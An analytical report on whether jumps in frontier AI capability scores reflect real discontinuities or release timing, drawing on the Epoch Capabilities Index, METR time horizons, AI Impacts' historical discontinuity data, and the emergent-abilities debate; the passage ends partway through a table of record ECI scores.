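# Step changes in frontier AI model releases and the models held back before launch

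## How a frontier model is made, launched and scored

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. The companies that build these models improve them continually but release them at intervals, so people outside the companies see progress in steps. Some steps may be real breaks in the pace of progress, while others may only reflect the timing of launches. The difference matters for forecasting and for security, because a large gain that exists only inside one company is worth stealing.

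For example, staff at the American company Anthropic could use an early version of its language model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published a full account of the model's abilities in its *System Card* (2026), the kind of report on abilities and risks that usually accompanies a new model. The company reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The public learned of the leap on a single day. Inside the company, it may have been just as abrupt, or it may have built up over weeks of training, and these possibilities call for different conclusions about how fast AI is moving.

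### From pretraining to release

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, or "snapshots" in Anthropic's vocabulary.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Anthropic pretrained Mythos Preview on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. At this stage a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic aimed for an assistant that acts in line with Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

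By this point several versions of the model exist. Besides snapshots from different points in training, Anthropic had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used in some of its tests for dangerous abilities.

From here on, testing and use overlap. Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect Mythos Preview to be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to wide internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and software) began once the model had passed. Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the makers of the software) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for risks such as cyberattacks,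 weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. On 7 April, Anthropic gave it a limited release to a small number of partners who maintain important software and may use the model only for cybersecurity. Most frontier models go on to general release, where anyone can pay to use them, but Anthropic decided against this for Mythos Preview.

A model's weights are worth stealing long before the public hears of the model. A checkpoint from early in pretraining is worth little, because most of the learning is still to come. A thief who copied the weights at the end of pretraining would get a model that has absorbed the main body of data, but would still have to do the post-training. From the first internal version onward, the weights are those of a working assistant, which stays secret until launch. A thief who took the helpful-only version would not need to remove safeguards.

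A model can be called "finished" at the end of pretraining, on the first day of internal use, at the final snapshot, or on the day the company decides it is fit to sell. The six weeks for Mythos Preview are counted from first internal use. The wait was longer from the end of pretraining and presumably shorter from the final snapshot, because Anthropic describes the February model as the "first early version" and ran most of the published evaluations on the final one. Two people can therefore quote quite different delays for the same model and both be right, so a claim that a company "sat on" a model for months means little without a starting date.

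### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Deciding whether a launch was a jump requires a scale, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) makes a bad one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. An old model and a new one may also never have been run on the same benchmark. The paper therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

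The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model rates as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can search for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, from 1,324 scores.

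Each score follows from three numbers, which Epoch AI combines in one formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise as *C* passes *D*. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

A benchmark's slope affects how large a jump between models appears. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same model would therefore look like a much bigger advance if the company's launch post included only the ARC-AGI result than if it included only the WeirdML result.

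The formula fixes only the relative positions of models, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores have no maximum and are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the other main measure.

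Some of the index's limits make steps harder to measure. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so an old model's score can shift a little although the model has not changed. Every score except the two anchors has an uncertainty interval, which can be wider than a small step. Developers can also train towards popular tests. The most fundamental limit is that the index gives each model a single number, and Ho and colleagues admit that capability does not really reduce to one. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model that improves greatly in one specialised field may therefore score barely higher on the index. This matters for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld largely because of its skill at hacking.

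### The METR time horizon

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%.

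The measure first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and people often misread it. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works alone; agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, so the horizon is less informative about work that depends on knowing a project well.

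Step changes are hard to judge mainly because measurements of the most capable models are noisy. METR can place a model accurately only if its test suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), from below the GPT-5.2 estimate to about eleven times that estimate. This range was too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. METR later warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. It responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added far longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated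 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Equal multiples in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of that rise falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the improvement.

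METR's regular chart covers public models, and Epoch AI can rate a model only when it has usable scores from at least four benchmarks. As a result, most checkpoints between launches are missing from the record that outsiders use to look for jumps.

### What counts as a discontinuity

The research group AI Impacts defined a jump, or "discontinuity", for a study of technological history that it undertook partly to learn whether AI progress is likely to be abrupt. AI Impacts (2019) measures a discontinuity's size by calculating how many years the progress from the last record to the new one would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed.

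Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model beats the old record by 9 points three months after it was set. Nine points is nine months of progress at that rate, but only three months have passed, so the discontinuity is six months. If the same model had appeared nine months after the last record, the discontinuity would be zero. AI Impacts says explicitly that if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the jump does not count as a discontinuity.

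The group calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, since a surprising point in a sparse or erratic series may not mean much. This judgment would matter a lot in AI, where the series are only a few years old.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summed up the results for 37 technological trends (38 by the count in her own summary). Ten events were both large and robust:

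- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7

About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust discontinuity, but AI Impacts had gone looking for discontinuous trends, so Grace treats the figure as an upper bound at best. Only 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey with looser criteria, found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies.

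The size of a jump depended heavily on what was measured. The first transatlantic cable beat ships by a huge margin for a short message, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by sea. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but they were no clear jump in destruction per dollar. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess programs and image recognition, showed a discontinuity of even ten years, although many people remember AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, as a breakthrough. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems, because ten years is an enormous lead in AI and the image-recognition trend before AlexNet was only two years long. For frontier models, it makes more sense to keep the same definition of a discontinuity but measure it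 in months.

Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of these at least one coincided with a discontinuity. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a real jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but an apparent jump caused by launch timing would not.

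### Three questions that are easy to run together

A new model's wide lead over everything on the market does not by itself show that progress has jumped, that the company had hidden the model for a long time, or that a thief who broke in a month earlier would have stolen something very valuable. Nor does any one of these three claims imply another.

Whether a model is a real step change depends on the earlier trend and the time since the last record. How long the company held it back is a separate question, since a model can wait for half a year and still be no better than the trend predicts. A company can also start selling a model that is a real step change within days of the final checkpoint, which leaves very little time to steal it while it is secret. Whether the gain sits in a few unreleased checkpoints depends on what the weights are worth without the rest of the company. METR, for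 instance, scores a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and a copy of the weights does not include the scaffold.

Including the models that companies hold back may change the answer to whether the steps are real. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems that build better AI systems), the blogger thezvi discussed a METR study of Anthropic in November 2026. He wrote that with public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart, because the points then suggest a general acceleration.

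## Why steady progress can look like jumps, and what makes a real jump

If a company's researchers make its next model slightly better every week, at the same rate all year, customers will still see a leap at every launch. The size of that leap is easy to calculate, and a launch is evidence of something unusual only if it improves on the previous model by more than that.

### Steps from a steady developer

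Suppose the best model a developer could finish on a given day improves by *g* points a year on an index such as the ECI. The definition excludes half-trained checkpoints because they may score badly. Every *T* months the company freezes a model's weights, and it releases that model *L* months later.

Each frozen model is better than the one before by *T* months of progress. The company releases them in order, so the public score rises by the same amount at each launch:

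$$\text{step} = g \times \frac{T}{12}$$

The delay *L* does not affect the size of the steps. If the company holds every model for longer, the public just sees each one later. A big leap can therefore be explained by a long interval between models, but not by a long wait before launch.

The delay does matter for the internal-public gap, the difference between the company's best finished model and its best public one. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the company has a finished but unreleased model for *L* months out of every *T*. During those months it is a full step ahead of the public. For the rest of the cycle its best finished model is already on sale and the gap is zero. The average is

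$$\text{average gap} = \frac{L}{T} \times g\,\frac{T}{12} = g \times \frac{L}{12}$$

and *T* cancels out. However often the company launches, the public is behind by *L* months of progress on average.

The figures below are for illustration, though they are not far from measured growth rates.

| Developer | *g* (points a year) | *T* (months) | *L* (months) | Public step | Share of time with a finished, unreleased model | Average gap |
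|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, frequent launches | 14 | 4 | 2 | 4.7 points | 50% | 2.3 points |
| Slow, annual launches | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 points | 58% | 4.1 points |
| Fast, long delays | 14 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 points | 100% | 7 points |

The slower developer's research moves at half the speed of the other's, yet each of its launches looks like a 50% bigger leap. Neither company produces a discontinuity, because every step is exactly on trend.

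In the last row *L* exceeds *T*, so the company freezes its next model before it has released the previous one. It always has at least one unreleased model, and half the time it has two. The gap alternates between 4.7 and 9.3 points, and the formula for the average still holds. Such a company might well discard the older model and release the newer one. The public would then see a jump of 9.3 points only four months after the last launch, although nothing unusual had happened in the research.

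### Uneven delays and rival developers

That last case shows how uneven delays can turn steady progress into a discontinuity. Suppose the developer that freezes a model every four months releases one model three months after freezing it and the next after only one month. The launches come two months apart, but the second model is better by four months of progress. By the AI Impacts measure, this is a discontinuity of two months.

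The false discontinuity equals the fall in delay from one model to the next, so it can't be longer than the earlier model's delay. If a company finished its last model three months before releasing it, and the next model is eight months ahead of the trend at launch, a shorter delay can explain at most three of those months.

When several companies compete, the industry's best score rises in smaller, more frequent steps than any one company's. Suppose three companies are equally good, each improves at 14 points a year, and each launches a model every four months, evenly staggered. A new record then arrives about every six weeks and beats the old one by about 1.6 points, though each company can truthfully announce a gain of 4.7 points over its own previous model. If each model is held for two months before launch, it is 3.1 points ahead of everything on the market when finished but only 1.6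 points ahead at launch, because a rival has released a model in the meantime.

This smoothing depends on the companies being close together. If one is more than *T* months ahead of the rest, it sets every record, and the industry frontier moves by that company's full step.

### What produces a real jump

A jump is real only if the company's own progress departs from its earlier rate. Training on a much larger scale can cause this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 25-fold increase takes two years, so a company that achieves it in one is ahead of the trend. Performance tends to rise by a predictable amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, a regularity that researchers call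 a scaling law, so the developer can expect the jump even if the public does not.

Money limits this kind of jump. Bengio and colleagues estimated that frontier training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and that the next generation would cost $1–10 billion. Few companies can readily multiply such sums by 25. The returns may also disappoint. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws. The steamship *Great Eastern*, one of the ten large jumps in the AI Impacts collection, is an extreme precedent. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it seems nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

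A new training method can raise capability without a larger budget. According to Bengio and colleagues, better algorithms have made training two to six times more efficient each year and can also enable new kinds of abilities. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Most such improvements are small and frequent, and are already part of *g*. A discontinuity requires a single improvement worth many months of ordinary progress, and people usually claim that the first reasoning models were one.

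New methods often have room for further improvement. Physicists thought that theory ruled out superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance) above about 30 kelvin, until researchers found one in an unexpected class of ceramics in 1986. The temperature at which that first ceramic superconducted was barely above the old trend. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and the record reached about 125 by 1988. AI Impacts thinks the new technology changed the rate of progress more than it produced a single jump.

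The remaining cause is a threshold at which a task becomes possible. The first aeroplane in 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner of 1909. But it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the speed record for the crossing. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range for sixteen years. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose about fourfold in one day.

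Someone who had followed the range of aeroplanes would not have found this very surprising. AI Impacts makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile must fly extremely fast to travel between continents, so anyone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast a jump in the speed of long-range attack. Crossing a threshold makes a jump real for the people it affects, but whether the jump was predictable depends on whether anyone was measuring the quantity approaching the threshold.

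### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models may cross thresholds of this kind as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion.

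Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model with the same general design as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion parameters did better than chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less exciting explanation. Many of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a model must produce *k* tokens (the units in which it reads and writes, such as a digit or part of a word), and each has probability *p* of being correct. If the errors are independent, then

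$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,k}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. As *N* grows, *p* climbs smoothly towards 1. Accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, and the effect is stronger for longer answers. Errors are not really independent, as the paper concedes, but the curves resemble the published ones. The table applies the second formula to tasks of 5 and 50 steps.

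| Chance that each step is right | All 5 steps right | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 78% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only exact answers as correct, the models showed the familiar jump. They then took the same outputs and counted the token changes needed to correct each answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly. The researchers also generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand. With more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic got a few answers right.

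"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reported that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tests. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when its answers were rescored with a rule that accounts for the probability the model gave each option. The paper also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models, which nobody had thought emergent, by counting an image as a success only when the error fell below a cutoff.

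Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might disguise gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they had found the underlying probabilities improving while the scores stayed flat. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later blog post by Wei, defends the concept anyway. For many tasks, people want the exact answer, and someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Some jumps also survive a change of scoring. On one task, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet, the smooth measure also has a kink, and on others several measures that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. Wei also knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure to predict when the exact score would jump.

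I think this last objection is the strongest for anyone who has to plan ahead, because redrawing a jump as a smooth curve afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains why by describing an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. A coach can predict success by measuring the height. But for a complicated reasoning task, researchers may not know which component skills to measure until some model has already solved it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complains that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement, or when.

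There is also direct evidence of thresholds that do not come from the scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers (successive stages of computation). This shows that such thresholds can exist, but one task is little evidence of how common they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, cites broader evidence of sharp transitions within single training runs, both in continuous measures and in the models' internal representations. It concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

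The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, but they explicitly do not rule out that language models can have such abilities. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues accept that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. They report that experts disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and that it is still unclear whether new forecasting methods will help.

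The most important distinction in judging a launch is between specific abilities and overall performance. An index built from dozens of benchmarks can rise steadily while individual skills appear abruptly, because it averages over many thresholds that different models cross at different times. A new model may therefore have a dangerous skill that its predecessor lacked, even if the index rises smoothly. A startling new skill is also only weak evidence that overall progress has jumped.

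### Why the scale changes the size of a step

Even with perfect data, the size of a step depends on the scale used to measure it. The fast developer from the earlier example gains 4.7 ECI points at every launch. At the original rate of about five points per doubling of the METR time horizon, each launch multiplies the horizon by roughly 1.9. Starting from one hour, successive models reach 1.9, 3.6, 7 and 13 hours. Progress looks steady on a chart of ECI points because the steps are equal, but the same models show explosive growth on a chart of hours because each launch adds nearly as much as all earlier progress combined.

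Neither chart is simply wrong, because test results reliably rank models but do not establish that equal numbers of points are equal gains in capability. The ECI's even spacing comes from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same shape of curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The time horizon has a natural unit, but an extra hour need not represent the same added skill at every task length. The right scale depends on the question. A company deciding whether to hand a 50-step job to a model should look at the chance of finishing the job, where a small gain in reliability per step makes a large difference. Someone trying to forecast the next model would do better to look at the reliability of each step.

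Measuring a jump in months of earlier progress removes some of this arbitrariness, but the answer still depends on the curve used to extend the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. AI Impacts found that the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI trends are short, so several curves can fit them, and each gives a different size for the latest jump.

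### Telling a real jump from an effect of timing

The simplest check is to redraw the chart with each model at the date its developer finished it. In the steady-progress model, this puts every point on a straight line. Uneven delays explain any jump that disappears, but a jump that remains needs another explanation. Outsiders often lack these dates, but they can still apply that model's limit, which is that release timing cannot produce a discontinuity longer than the previous model's delay. The calculation must use the trend from before the launch, because a line fitted through the new model as well will bend towards it and hide part of the jump.

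Scores for models and checkpoints between launches are better evidence still, if the developer publishes them. If the scores of successive internal models climb evenly towards the new score, the public saw many small gains at once. The jump is real if the scores stay on the old trend until one change in training and then leap. Checkpoints from a single run are harder to interpret, because a model can improve fast during training even when the finished model is exactly on trend.

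A real jump should also appear when performance is measured in other ways. Researchers can rescore the same answers with partial credit, add questions that weaker models have some chance of answering, and check for the gain on benchmarks with other formats. If the gain appears only on tests that require a long chain of correct steps, the underlying improvement may be ordinary, although the new ability to finish long tasks may still matter a great deal.

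Later launches help distinguish the explanations. If a company rushed out one model and then returned to its usual delay, the wait for the next model is longer and the apparent lead disappears. A permanent cut in delays brings every later model out the same few months earlier, but doesn't change how fast the models improve. A single oversized training run can make the models after it look poor for a while. After a new method, the series may stay above the old trend line or climb faster, as the superconductors did.

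Finally, one can measure how long other companies take to match the new model. Unlike most measures, this one doesn't depend on how a scale spaces the models' scores. If rivals need nine months to reach the same score, the lead was nine months on any scale that puts the models in the same order. The measure can miss a real jump, because a new method may spread quickly once its inventor has shown that it works. But a lead much longer than the usual interval between rival launches is hard to attribute to release dates.

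## What trend fits across many models show

A launch counts as a jump only relative to a trend, so it matters whether the trend itself has changed. Epoch AI has tested this several times and finds that frontier models began to improve roughly twice as fast at some point in 2024. The timing is less clear, and so is whether the change came all at once.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which tracks four measures. The first is the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second is the METR time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where regular doubling appears as a straight line. The third is an index that combines several sets of mathematics problems, using the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. The fourth is a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get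 five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from the slowest growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Score at time *t* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | A constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate *a* + *bt* for reasoning models and for the rest | A jump and a new rate when reasoning models arrive |
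| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break at the best-fitting date | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | Compounding growth |
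| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later scores. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation: it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured the prediction errors on later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. The main result was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose that period in advance, because a longer one would have used up too much of a short series.

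It also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score each day, which stays flat between records and jumps when a new one is set. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next and took a daily value from it. This addresses the problem that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, because a gain of four points over 100 days counts as 0.04 points a day whether it came in one launch or five.

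The broad conclusions were the same with all four. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at such a restricted setting. But the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to detect a real break.

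The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Several curves with continuous acceleration predicted about as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice matters a lot for forecasts because progress should now be steady at the new rate under the split, but should increase each year under an exponential or hyperbolic curve. The split also has an advantage that cross-validation does not remove, because someone has to assign each model to a group, and the idea of grouping them this way came from seeing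 what happened in 2024.

### When the pace changed

In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for the date of the change without sorting the models into types. It took the 17 models that had held the ECI record since December 2021 and fitted two straight lines that met at a single date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an 85% faster rate that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the later rate ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Two lines did better than one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line.

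A later Epoch AI page, with data from 1 September 2026, again fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The record score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The gap between the two rates is wider than in the earlier analysis, partly because this one starts in 2023 and so leaves out the steep climb from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which raised the earlier analysis's rate before the break.

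OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval for the break, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before that launch, which suggests that o1 didn't cause the whole acceleration.

Part of the puzzle comes from fitting two lines that have to meet. Such a fit cannot represent a sudden jump, so it approximates one by starting the steeper line early. In the September 2026 figures, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 on the day of the o1 launch and the other line at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the reasoning line would meet the other in early February 2024. (This calculation and the others below are the author's own, based on Epoch AI's tables.) A real jump in September 2024 could therefore produce an apparent bend that spring.

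But progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 7.6 points in just over eight months, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval gives an earlier rate of only about 7 points a year. Some of the later non-reasoning models may have benefited from research on reasoning.

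So the launch of o1 does not fully explain the speedup. Epoch AI similarly calls the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models imperfect. Within a few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The trend fits show that progress sped up around then, but they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

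### METR's time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes this. When Epoch AI searched METR's series for a break, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which was smaller and later than the one it found on the ECI.

Epoch AI used results from METR's older set of tasks, on which GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, o1-preview 22 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 289 minutes. The horizon doubled about every nine months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about every four months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Doubling times calculated from pairs of models are crude, but these agree well with the ECI. At five ECI points per doubling, 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months and 14 points a year means one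 every four. This agreement is expected because Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The two measures differ on individual launches, however. On the ECI, the first reasoning models were the largest step in the series up to mid-2026. Someone following only METR's time horizon would probably not have identified their arrival in September 2024 as a turning point. On METR's tasks, o1-preview reached 22 minutes when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 19, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes the following month. The biggest steps in METR's series after GPT-4 were the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which roughly doubled the previous best, and Claude Opus 4.5, which multiplied it by 1.8.

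None of these steps is measured precisely. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, which includes the estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the two OpenAI models that had set the previous records. The estimates became less precise during 2026, as the best models approached METR's 16-hour limit. A doubling time that combines the older tasks with the longer ones of November 2026 also partly reflects the change of test. The series is good evidence of fast growth since 2024, but it doesn't reliably show the size of any one jump in 2026.

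### How concentrated the gains are

If large gains are concentrated in a few models, those models should account for most of the rise in the record score. In the table Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, the record rises 36.3 points in 17 steps, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The steps and shares below were calculated for this report, and the intervals are Epoch AI's.

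| Release date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Share of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 | 18% |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 17% |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 9% |
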